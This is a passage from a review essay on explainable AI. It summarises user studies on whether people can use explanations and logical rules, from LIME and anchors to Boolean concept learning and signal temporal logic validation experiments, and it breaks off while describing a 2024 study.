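Fidelity has a similar weakness as a stand-in for understanding. Baer and colleagues gave four groups overlays that matched the decisive stretch of the curve by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. The groups predicted 69, 62.5, 54 and 52.5 per cent of the test curves correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. Badly placed overlays clearly reduced accuracy, but the difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70 and 55 because people were already close to guessing. Even with perfect overlays, many people never did much better than chance.

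### Accuracy, caution and speed

A simulation task can give opposite results depending on how the researcher scores it. Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, their own earlier method. An anchor is a rule such as "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the class is positive". When the rule applies to a variation of the original input, the model should give the same class at least 95 per cent of the time. LIME gives each feature a positive or negative weight that approximates its influence near one input, but it does not indicate how far from that input the weights still apply.

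The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. In one part of the study, they predicted whether a model would classify people as earning more than $50,000 a year, and in another, whether a model would predict that a released prisoner would be rearrested. They first looked through ten of the model's predictions, then saw an explanation of one prediction, then explanations of two. After each step, they predicted the model's answers for ten new people. The rest of the study used a model that answers questions about images, and the students predicted its answers to 20 questions before seeing explanations and 20 after. The researchers told the students to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

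The table gives the results after one explanation. The column for all cases is the product of the two columns before it, so it is roughly the share of all questions the students answered correctly.

| Task and method | Correct when answering | Cases answered | Correct out of all cases | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% | 28.5 |
| Income, anchors | 100% | 43.1% | 43% | 13.0 |
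| Rearrest, LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 54% | 24.6 |
| Rearrest, anchors | 97.8% | 24.6% | 24% | 14.4 |
| First image, LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 41% | 8.6 |
| First image, anchors | 93.0% | 31.9% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Second image, LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 41% | 11.1 |
| Second image, anchors | 98.9% | 27.3% | 27% | 3.7 |

Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise how often the students were right when they answered. By this measure, anchors did much better than LIME on three tasks and about as well on rearrest. The students also answered faster with anchors on all four. But on every task they gave more correct answers in total with LIME. With anchors, they could see when the rule's conditions did not hold, and they then mostly chose "I don't know".

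Which method is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, anchors score higher on the income cases, with a net 43 per cent against 33 for LIME, but LIME scores much higher on the rearrest cases, with 53 against 24. Before they saw any explanation, the students answered 63.5 per cent of the rearrest cases and got 83 per cent of those right. They therefore answered about 53 per cent of all the rearrest cases correctly, more than twice as many as with one anchor. The anchor made their answers more accurate mainly by making them more cautious about when to answer.

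The results changed again after students saw a second explanation. On income, their accuracy on the questions they answered was 90 per cent with LIME and 87 per cent with anchors. On rearrest, it fell to 73 per cent with LIME and stayed at 96 per cent with anchors. Each student used anchors for one of these datasets and LIME for the other, so the figures come from small groups, and some of these changes may be due to chance.

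The same paper also reports a test without people, in which a simulated reader applied each LIME explanation to every new case. On the rearrest data, this reader was right 66 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The students did much better after one explanation, getting 98 per cent of their answers right, because they left almost half the cases unanswered. How realistic a simulated reader is depends on how accurately the researcher has guessed the way people use an explanation.

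### Naming a reason and predicting the answer

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested whether rules help people understand a system that advises on insulin doses. The system was fictitious, and the participants, who did not have diabetes, imagined that they did. In each situation, the system used factors such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature to advise a higher or lower dose than usual.

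The first experiment had 45 participants in three equal groups. One group saw rules, which stated the threshold at which the system would have given different advice. Another saw two similar past situations, one where the advice had been correct and one where the alternative had been correct. The third group saw no explanations. All participants saw the system's advice in 18 situations, then predicted its advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it.

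The people who had seen rules were significantly better than either of the other groups at naming the decisive factor, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. So whether researchers find evidence that rules improve understanding can depend on which of these abilities they test.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that if-then rules of this type are not enough for people to predict a system's behaviour. But with 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The task was also partly a memory test, because people had to apply thresholds they had seen earlier. The advice may also have been too easy to guess, since even people who saw no explanations named the decisive factor almost 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

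An explanation that helps people predict a model's output may not help them reason about counterfactuals. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports 39 user tests that measured how much different explanations improved people's ability to predict a model. For data in tables, LIME improved ordinary simulation by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. It improved counterfactual simulation by 5 points, with a margin of 11, so it may not have helped at all. Explanations based on prototypes, which compare a case with a typical one, did improve counterfactual simulation. LIME's benefit was also limited to tables, as it improved ordinary simulation for text by only 1 point, with a margin of almost 10.

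### Making decisions with an AI's help

In real life, people usually see an AI's answer and need to decide whether to follow it; they rarely need to predict it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether results from simulation tasks, in which people predict the AI's answer, also hold for these decisions.

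Buçinca and colleagues showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, gave two types of explanation. One was a set of four photographs of similar meals. The other was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which people could use to work out the answer. Buçinca and colleagues describe these lists as general rules, but the lists are not if-then rules with thresholds, so the results are only indirect evidence about logical formulas.

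In the simulation task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either type of explanation, but most preferred the example photographs and trusted the AI more when it used them.

In the decision task, participants had to judge the fat content themselves. Of the 102, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw its recommendations and both types of explanation. This time, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists and 65 per cent trusted the AI more when it used them, so the preference had reversed. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

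The two types of explanation led to similar accuracy overall, but when the AI was wrong, people who saw example photographs gave the correct answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who saw ingredient lists. The simulation task had not revealed this difference, and people overlooked more of the AI's errors with the type of explanation they trusted more.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference between the tasks comes from the effort they require. A simulation task forces people to study the explanation, while in a decision task they can ignore it and accept the recommendation. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example photographs, as people had in the simulation task. Having to talk may have made them pay attention to the explanations, but the study offers only weak support for this because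 it had so few people.

Explanations improved decisions somewhat. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its recommendations alone and 74 per cent with explanations as well. But someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 75 per cent.

Van der Waa and colleagues found no clear improvement in their second experiment, in which another 45 people chose insulin doses themselves. The system's advice was correct two thirds of the time, and people had a practice phase to learn when it was wrong. For instance, a higher dose was correct above 26 degrees Celsius, but the system only advised it above 31. People could learn the system's threshold of 31 from a rule, but not the correct threshold of 26.

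People who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than people who saw neither, whether or not the advice was correct, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The evidence of persuasion is weaker for rules than for examples, because the result for rules only just reached statistical significance and the researchers had left out one participant whose answers affected it.

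### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor way to find out, though it is the easiest. In van der Waa and colleagues' first experiment, people who had seen rules reported a better understanding of the system than people given no explanations did. But how well people thought they understood the system did not correlate significantly with how well they predicted its advice or named the decisive factor.

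Baer and colleagues also found a mismatch between how well people thought they understood the AI and how well they predicted its behaviour. With fully correct overlays, 59 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two least accurate kinds of overlay, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although these groups hardly did better than guessing. Ratings were somewhat related to performance when the overlays were fully correct, but mainly among people who were already predicting well. Ratings are therefore least useful for finding the people whom an explanation has misled.

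Opinions and performance sometimes agree. In the study of anchors, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME and 24 expected to be more accurate with them, and the answers they chose to give with anchors were highly accurate. The two who expected to do better with LIME were also more accurate with anchors. Ratings are worth collecting because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but ratings measure plausibility and satisfaction and cannot replace a test of what people can do.

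### How often researchers test these claims

Most papers that offer explanations don't test them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", which left 253 papers. They read these and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

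The true figure is probably higher, because the search did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such a test. It would also have missed the paper by Buçinca and colleagues, whose abstract describes three studies with people but contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested their claims.

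They also found problems with the tests themselves. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some tested only two or three experts. Many papers simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

In a more recent audit, *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the three main machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11 per cent of the papers included a user study, while 56 per cent claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them, so these percentages are approximate. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found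 that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. For such conferences, a rate of 10 to 20 per cent is therefore more realistic than 0.7 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which their audit did not cover.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only four had run a user study to evaluate their explanations. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem, and fifteen had difficulty explaining the results to the intended users. Even so, about three quarters considered the methods at least moderately helpful.

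The audit by Siu and colleagues is the closest to the question of logical rules. It covers temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic and which engineers use to specify how robots should behave. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret the formulas. Three of these papers cited social science research to support the claim, but none used that research to design its method, and none tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

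In these papers, "interpretable" seemed to mean that the numbers in a formula stood for something identifiable and that the formula was not too large, although the papers set no size limit. Siu and colleagues found only one paper that explicitly tried to make formulas learned from data more interpretable. It shortened them but offered no evidence that this helped readers. Siu and colleagues then tested readers' understanding themselves, and their 62 participants answered correctly in 45 per cent of the validation tasks.

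## What makes a logical rule hard for people to use

People may misjudge a rule because of its length, a "not", an unfamiliar term or the way its conditions combine. The argument's third premise is that people cannot work reliably with the formulas that exact rules require. How far this is true depends on which of these features cause trouble, and how much. Psychologists have studied the difficulty of logical concepts since about 1960, and computer scientists have more recently run similar experiments with rules that resemble the output of explanation methods.

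### Working memory

People can hold about seven items in working memory, and they can tell apart a similar number of levels of a single quantity, such as the pitch of a tone. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) suspected that this similarity was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Neither limit is a maximum length for a rule. Suppose someone is reading the rule "if age is over 60 and cholesterol is over 300, the class is high risk". They can check one condition at a time, and only have to remember whether every condition so far has held. This works as well for 20 conditions as for two, though it takes longer. Memory matters more when a rule has parts within parts, because the reader has to remember the result of one part while working out another. It also matters when the reader can no longer see the rule.

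### The length of the shortest formula

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people learn to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three ways, for example in colour (black or white), size (large or small) and shape (square or triangular). The many ways to split eight such objects in half are all variations on six types. People found some types much harder to learn than others, and for decades nobody had a simple explanation.

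Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed one. The Boolean complexity of a concept is the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it, where length is the number of times a feature appears in the formula. Consider two descriptions:

- black and large, or black and small
- black and large, or white and small

Each description mentions a feature four times and picks out two of the four combinations of colour and size. But in the first, size makes no difference, so it simplifies to "black", which has length 1. In the second, both features matter and no shorter formula is equivalent, so its length stays at 4.

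The table applies the measure to four of the six types. The other two also have length 6.

| Type | Objects in the group | Length of shortest formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | All black objects | 1 |
| II | Large black objects and small white objects | 4 |
| V | All white objects except the large square, plus the large black square | 6 |
| VI | Objects with an even number of these properties: black, large, square | 10 |

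A full list of the four objects in any of these groups has 12 features, three for each object. The list for type I can be shortened to a single word, but the list for type VI can hardly be shortened. The shortened lengths match the order of difficulty in the 1961 experiments, where type I was the easiest, followed by type II, the three types of length 6, which were about equally hard, and type VI.

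Feldman tested the idea on 41 types of concept with 215 people, using drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each concept, people first saw all the members of an invented species displayed above all the non-members for 10 to 20 seconds. They then saw the amoebas one by one and said which belonged to the species. They made more mistakes when a concept's shortest formula was longer, and fewer when the smaller of the two groups was labelled as the species. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

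The second factor may explain the older finding that people learn "and" concepts more easily than "or" concepts. "Black and large" is as long as "black or large", but it covers only one of the four combinations of colour and size, while "black or large" covers three. On Feldman's account, "and" is easier because it usually defines the smaller group.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called this an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept. There are two further reasons for caution when applying it to the rules that explain neural networks. First, Feldman's participants never saw a formula. They worked out each concept from examples, so the experiment measured how hard a concept is to learn, not how hard a written rule is to read. Second, Feldman's measure was the length of the shortest formula for a concept, and the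 formula people are given may be much longer. Labbaf and colleagues' heart-attack formulas had an average of 51 terms when they came out of the solver and about four after an exhaustive search for unnecessary ones. The concept may be much simpler than the original formula suggests, but someone given that formula has to discover this alone. There is no fast general method for finding the shortest formula, even for a computer, and Feldman's own lengths come from approximate techniques.

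The other reason is that Feldman's features each had only two values, so his rules contained no inequalities. If each inequality counts as one symbol, "age is over 60" is rated as simple as one that multiplies 13 measurements by 13 different weights and adds them up. Length also depends on the vocabulary. Type VI takes ten symbols when written with "and", "or" and "not", but someone who can count may describe it as "an even number".

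### Negation

The word "not" adds nothing to Boolean complexity, so "black" and "not black" both have length 1, but people find negation harder. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to judge or complete statements about numbers, for example that a number is not odd. People judged affirmative statements faster when they were true, and negative statements faster when they were false. Those who could describe their method said they got rid of the negation, either by reading "not odd" as "even" or by ignoring the "not" and reversing their answer.

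Rewording a rule to remove a negation is easy when the negation applies to one condition. "Not over 60" becomes "60 or under". It is harder when the negation applies to a group of conditions. "Not both over 60 and with cholesterol over 300" becomes "60 or under, or with cholesterol of 300 or under", and a reader who forgets to change the "and" to "or" gets a different rule. A computer can do this rewording before anyone sees the rule, without affecting what the rule guarantees, so the difficulty of negation comes partly from wording and is not built into exact rules.

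### Feeding and treating aliens

Lage and colleagues compared several kinds of complexity in the same type of rule set. They wrote all the rules by hand and made them about aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In one version, a computer system had supposedly learned which foods each alien likes in different circumstances, for example that an alien who is calm, or grumpy in the rain, wants dairy or vegetables. In the other, it had learned which medicines suit each alien's symptoms. Each question was about a new alien with its own rules, which stayed on the screen next to a dictionary that listed, for instance, bagels, rice and pasta as grains.

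Participants chose a meal or medicine that would suit the alien (simulation), judged whether a given recommendation would suit it (verification), or judged whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different (counterfactual).

Separate experiments varied three properties of the rules:

- Size. The rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the part of each line that named the foods or medicines had 2 or 5 terms.
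- New concepts. The rules relied on 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions. Either a separate line gave the combination a name, which the other lines then used, or the combination appeared in full wherever it was needed.
- Repetition. Each condition appeared in the rules 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

With two subject areas, this made six experiments. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed the answers of 367 of these 900 people. They left out almost everyone else for failing two rounds of three practice questions, and six people for taking more than five minutes over one question.

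The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in the output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts and naming them both had statistically significant effects for recipes and for medicines, while repetition had no significant effect for either. After a correction for the number of tests, size had a significant effect for only one of the two. The paper's results table gives this as medicines, but its text gives it as recipes.

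A new concept therefore took people as long as five or six extra lines. However, the questions required people to use every new concept, while they could skim most of the extra lines, which described situations that did not apply. The result may mainly show that people need more time for steps they have to reason through than for text they can skip. If so, the number of conditions a reader must check predicts difficulty better than the total number of conditions.

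None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. This seems to contradict premise 3, but Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and set no time limit. In trial runs with time pressure, accuracy was much lower, so a busy doctor might make mistakes where these participants only slowed down. The participants had also already shown in practice questions that they could use such rules. Many of the people who failed those questions were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have been unable to do the task.

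The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were 4 to 5.5 times lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions, and people took 14 to 21 seconds longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that people answering counterfactual questions simulated first and then took a further step.

People also rated difficulty from 1 to 5, and their ratings followed the same pattern as the times. Going from 2 lines to 10 raised the rating by about 0.4 points, and going from one new concept to five raised it by 0.7 to 1 point. The way people were paid may have partly affected these ratings, since those who finished faster earned more per hour.

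### Why naming a concept slowed people down

An earlier version of Lage and colleagues' study had already found that turning several conditions into one named concept made people slower, by 15 seconds on recipes and 12 seconds on medicines. That version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used only verification questions and analysed the answers of 452 out of 600 people. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help because, if memory holds a limited number of chunks, combining conditions this way should make a rule easier to handle.

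The earlier results differ from the later ones in other respects. Each extra line added more than three seconds, about three times as much as in the later study. Each repetition added about two seconds, an effect that was clearly significant for recipes. Accuracy on medicines fell significantly as the rule set got longer but rose significantly with the number of new concepts, perhaps because the harder questions made people concentrate. The finding about names is therefore more secure than the exact time added by any other change, or the conclusion that complexity does not affect accuracy.

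Part of the explanation is that a named concept adds a line, so the reader has to look up the definition elsewhere and then return. Narayanan and colleagues thought the effect was too large for this to be the whole explanation. The names themselves may also have been unhelpful. In one of their examples, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy". Unlike a doctor reading the name of a familiar syndrome, a reader cannot recognise this concept, and has no chance to learn it because the next question is about another alien. The experiments show that a definition people use only once makes a rule harder to use, but they do not show whether familiar names help.

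Evidence on meaningful names is also mixed. Fürnkranz and colleagues show that intermediate concepts can make a rule set much shorter. Determining whether five yes-or-no features include an even or odd number of "yes" values takes 16 rules if each rule refers directly to the features, but only eight if the rules first work out the answer for two features, then for three, and so on. They expect people to find the shorter version easier, but know of no psychological study that confirms this. They also describe an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which people answered questions about family trees using logical definitions of relations such as "grandfather". Meaningful names did not consistently make people faster than meaningless ones.

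### Grouping and removing details

Shortening a rule does not always require new names. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two other ways to simplify an explanation: grouping details that have the same effect and removing details that make no difference.

In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or mud. The explanation for one flower might be that it has spiky leaves, has a head larger than its leaves, and needs water because it grows in water. If all the flowers being compared have spiky leaves, that condition doesn't distinguish between them, so a simplified explanation can leave it out. It can also group water and mud as "water or mud", since both lead to the same result.

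Saribatur and colleagues define exactly when this is allowed. Let P be the original rules, F the facts about one case, and m the simplification. The simplification is acceptable for a chosen set of cases if, for every F in the set,

m(answers of P for F) = answers of m(P) for m(F).

Simplifying before reasoning has to give the same result as reasoning first and simplifying afterwards, but only for the chosen cases. If someone later finds a flower without spiky leaves that needs water and has a large head, the simplified rule predicts a scent and the original does not. A formal explanation has to hold for every possible input, so this kind of removal can invalidate its guarantee. Grouping water and mud is safer because the original rule treats them identically for every flower.

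In the experiment, participants learned rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each with six attributes. For each kind, they saw two examples that fitted the rule, with explanations. They then classified six new examples without explanations, three that fitted the rule and three that did not. The full explanation for a cactus listed all six attributes, one of them phrased negatively as "no leaf-like shape". Different participants saw full explanations or explanations with grouping, removal, or both.

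Both versions with grouping led to significantly more correct answers than the full explanations, but removal alone did not. People who saw explanations with both grouping and removal also answered significantly faster than those who saw full explanations or grouping alone. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that grouping helps understanding and removal reduces effort.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The groups were small and unequal, with 19 people for full explanations, 19 for grouping, 15 for removal and 44 for both. These add up to 97, although the paper gives the total as 99. The overall test for differences in accuracy was only just significant, with a p-value of 0.049 against the usual limit of 0.05. The comparisons between pairs of groups had p-values of 0.009 and 0.016, but these appear to be uncorrected, and a standard correction for the six possible pairs would put both above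 0.05. The finding about speed is statistically stronger, but it depends on the group that saw both changes, because removal on its own showed no significant advantage.

The result is compatible with the finding that names slow people down. "Water or mud" is a list, not a new name, so it resembles the version of the alien rules in which people were faster. The tasks also measured different things. Lage and colleagues' readers could look at the rules while they answered, but these participants had to remember what they had learned, and a grouped condition may have been easier to remember or to apply to new examples.

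The full explanations may already have been simple enough, which would explain why removing details did not improve accuracy. Saribatur and colleagues also suggest that removing shared details may leave people without a clear picture of the category. For example, eye colour may distinguish a Siamese from other cats, but people learn little from it about what a cat is.

Across all types of explanation, people were right about 82 per cent of the examples that fitted the rule and 70 per cent of those that did not. When a rule joins six conditions with "and", an example can meet five of them and still fail. People had also seen only examples that fitted. Lower accuracy on examples that do not fit matters to anyone using a rule to find where a network's behaviour changes, because they need to recognise cases just outside the rule as well as those inside it.

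People's confidence did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, nor did their ratings of how useful the explanations were. They were somewhat more confident when they were right (80 out of 100) than when they were wrong (69).

### When people prefer longer rules

People sometimes prefer shorter rules, as we would expect if shorter rules are easier to use. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, showed people a timetable for two meetings and explanations of why an alternative would be worse. They measured an explanation's length by the number of people whose preferences it mentioned. Of the 64 participants who compared lengths two and three, 64 per cent found the shorter explanation easier to understand, as did 81 per cent of the 63 who compared lengths two and four. These results are opinions about ease, since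 nobody had to use the explanations to answer a question.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people also find shorter rules more convincing. They separate three properties often combined under "interpretable". A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what people already know. It is more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not justifiable, and few people would find it plausible.

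Earlier studies gave reasons to think that longer rules could be more plausible. In one, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. In another, 100 students considered larger models more understandable when they knew something about the subject, and smaller ones when they did not.

For their experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues used learning algorithms to generate pairs of rules that covered a similar number of cases but mostly differed in length. One short rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul odour. A longer rule with almost the same coverage requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Other pairs were about traffic accidents in different countries, quality of life in cities and film ratings. They chose topics that people would understand without being able to tell whether a rule was true.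 Online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada then said which rule in each pair was more plausible, and how strongly they preferred it. Across five experiments, 390 people made almost 3,000 judgements.

In the first experiment, which collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules, shorter rules had no clear advantage in any of the four subjects. The researchers compared length with preference using Kendall's τ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when people always prefer the longer rule. For traffic and films, τ was close to 0. People tended to prefer longer rules for quality of life, where τ was 0.20, and for mushrooms, where it was 0.37. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treated every judgement as independent even though many people gave several.

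Some of this preference probably came from misreading "and". In everyday language, "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other. A reader who understands a rule this way will think each added condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when it actually applies to fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this to an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in which people read about Linda, a woman with a strong interest in social justice. 85 per cent of them thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

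In their second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added screening questions about pairs of rules, one of which had conditions that could not all be true at once. People who understood "and" would notice that this rule could never apply. The share of people who failed the screening quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for rules about quality of life, and from 13 to 44 per cent for rules about mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of life (τ = −0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). The stricter quiz may also have selected more careful people, so understanding "and" may not fully explain the change.

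The failure rates are stronger evidence about premise 3 than the preferences are. The rules were short and used ordinary words, but the quiz still excluded almost a third of people in one subject and more than two fifths in the other once it tested whether they could recognise contradictory conditions.

In the third experiment, people judged pairs of rules about films after learning how many films each rule covered and what percentage of them it classified correctly. In one pair, one rule covered 995 films and classified 52 per cent of them correctly, while the other covered 55 and classified 53 per cent correctly. People preferred more accurate rules (τ = 0.24), but the number of films covered had no significant effect. This could be a problem for formal explanations, which are all 100 per cent accurate, so coverage is one of the main ways they differ. If people ignore coverage here too,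 a proven rule that applies to a single patient may seem as informative as one that applies to thousands.

In the fourth experiment, people often preferred a rule if it contained even one condition they considered highly relevant. Length can also make a rule more plausible in this way, because each added condition is another chance to include something that sounds important. In the fifth, the researchers used links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known the conditions were, but found no significant effect on preferences.

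Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no expert participants and no psychologist to advise on the design. More importantly, nobody in these experiments applied a rule to a case. People who misunderstand "and" can find a longer rule more plausible because they have understood it less well. The results are a good reason not to assume that people will accept the shortest rule, but they are not evidence that people can use long ones.

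### Formulas with 50 or 200 terms

No experiment described here used anything like the formulas that Labbaf and colleagues computed, which averaged 51 terms for their heart-attack network and 209 for their digit network. Each of Feldman's concepts could be written in about a dozen symbols or fewer, and the full cactus explanation listed six attributes. The largest rule sets in Lage and colleagues' study come closest in size, with ten lines that each contained five output terms plus conditions. But people only needed to find the line that applied to their alien and could ignore most of the others.

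A heart-attack formula with 51 conditions can therefore take longer to read than the extra minute implied by Lage and colleagues' figure of about one second per line. When "and" joins all 51 conditions, a patient fits the rule only if every one holds, so the reader cannot skip any. Each condition can also be a weighted sum of up to 13 measurements, so checking one patient by hand might take more than 600 multiplications.

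Small error rates also add up. Suppose a patient fits the rule, and a careful reader judges each condition correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of judging them all correctly is 96 per cent for 4 conditions, 60 per cent for 51 and 12 per cent for 209. The 99 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for formulas like these. But the calculation shows that accuracy can be high in experiments with short rules and still be low with long ones.

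A computer can do these checks, but the results don't show what the patients who fit the rule have in common, or whether "high risk" is an acceptable answer for all of them.

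## Experiments in which people judged behaviour from formulas

Deciding whether "high risk" is acceptable for every patient who fits a rule is a validation task. The closest experiments come from robotics. Researchers asked people whether a robot that obeys a given formula will always do what its users want. The formulas were written in signal temporal logic, which engineers use to describe behaviour over time.

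### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic starts from inequalities about quantities that change, such as "speed > 50". It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for stretches of time. G[a,b] means "always between times a and b", and F[a,b] means "at some time between a and b". The letters come from "globally" and "finally". An invented formula for a robot that has to fetch a flag without being caught by a guard is

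G[0,20](distance to guard > 1) and F[0,20](distance to flag = 0).

This means that the robot is always more than one square from the guard between times 0 and 20, and is at the flag at some time in that period.

One operator can also be nested inside another. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a safety requirement for a car's automatic transmission: for the next 27 time units, whenever the speed is above 50, the engine should be running at less than 3,000 revolutions "in three time units". The reader has to track a separate countdown for each moment of high speed. The phrase "in three time units" is also ambiguous, because it could mean exactly three units later or at any point within three units. Engineers use formulas partly because a formula has to specify which one is meant.

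### Why validation is demanding

Checking one path against the robot formula is easy. The reader follows the path step by step, makes sure that the robot never comes too close to the guard, and looks for a moment when it is at the flag. To validate the formula, the reader has to consider every path it allows. A formula φ is valid for a purpose when

for every behaviour b, if b satisfies φ, then b is acceptable.

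Suppose the robot wins only if it carries the flag home. The formula is then invalid, because it allows the robot to reach the flag and stay there. A reader cannot show that a formula is valid by finding winning paths, however many they find. If the robot can move in four directions or stand still, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 moves. Nobody can check every sequence the formula allows, so the reader needs either a general argument or a deliberate search for a losing path.

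A computer can do this check if someone writes the winning condition as a second formula. People are needed when the goal is hard to write as a formula, such as requiring a delivery robot to be considerate towards cyclists. Experiments use games because the researcher needs to know the right answer.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran their experiment after their audit found no paper that tested claims of interpretability on outsiders. Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and some were recruited from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. They learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, received an explanation of the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback.

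Each participant then made 30 judgements, drawn at random from 60 cases. A case consisted of a map and a specification for the blue team's movements. The red players never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because blue could meet it and still lose.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the highest scores.

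On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33 per cent. However, half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, more than the average participant.

People leaned towards "valid". Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In real use, wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous mistake, because the point of checking is to find the ways it can go wrong.

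Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although people tended to prefer the English text. The text version replaced the symbols with words, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. The length of the specification had no significant effect either, but the longest had only 49 symbols. In an interview with MIT News (2023), Siu said the rule sets were comparable to a paragraph of text at most and much shorter than those of any real system.

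People who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so when they were right and when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use. Siu and colleagues point out that people in this field rarely validate specifications by hand, and may need a different kind of training to do it well.

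### Making people draw examples

If people approve specifications too quickly, making them look at what each one allows might help. In 2024, researchers at the same laboratory tried this with 55 people and a similar game, in which a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time choosing only between valid and invalid.

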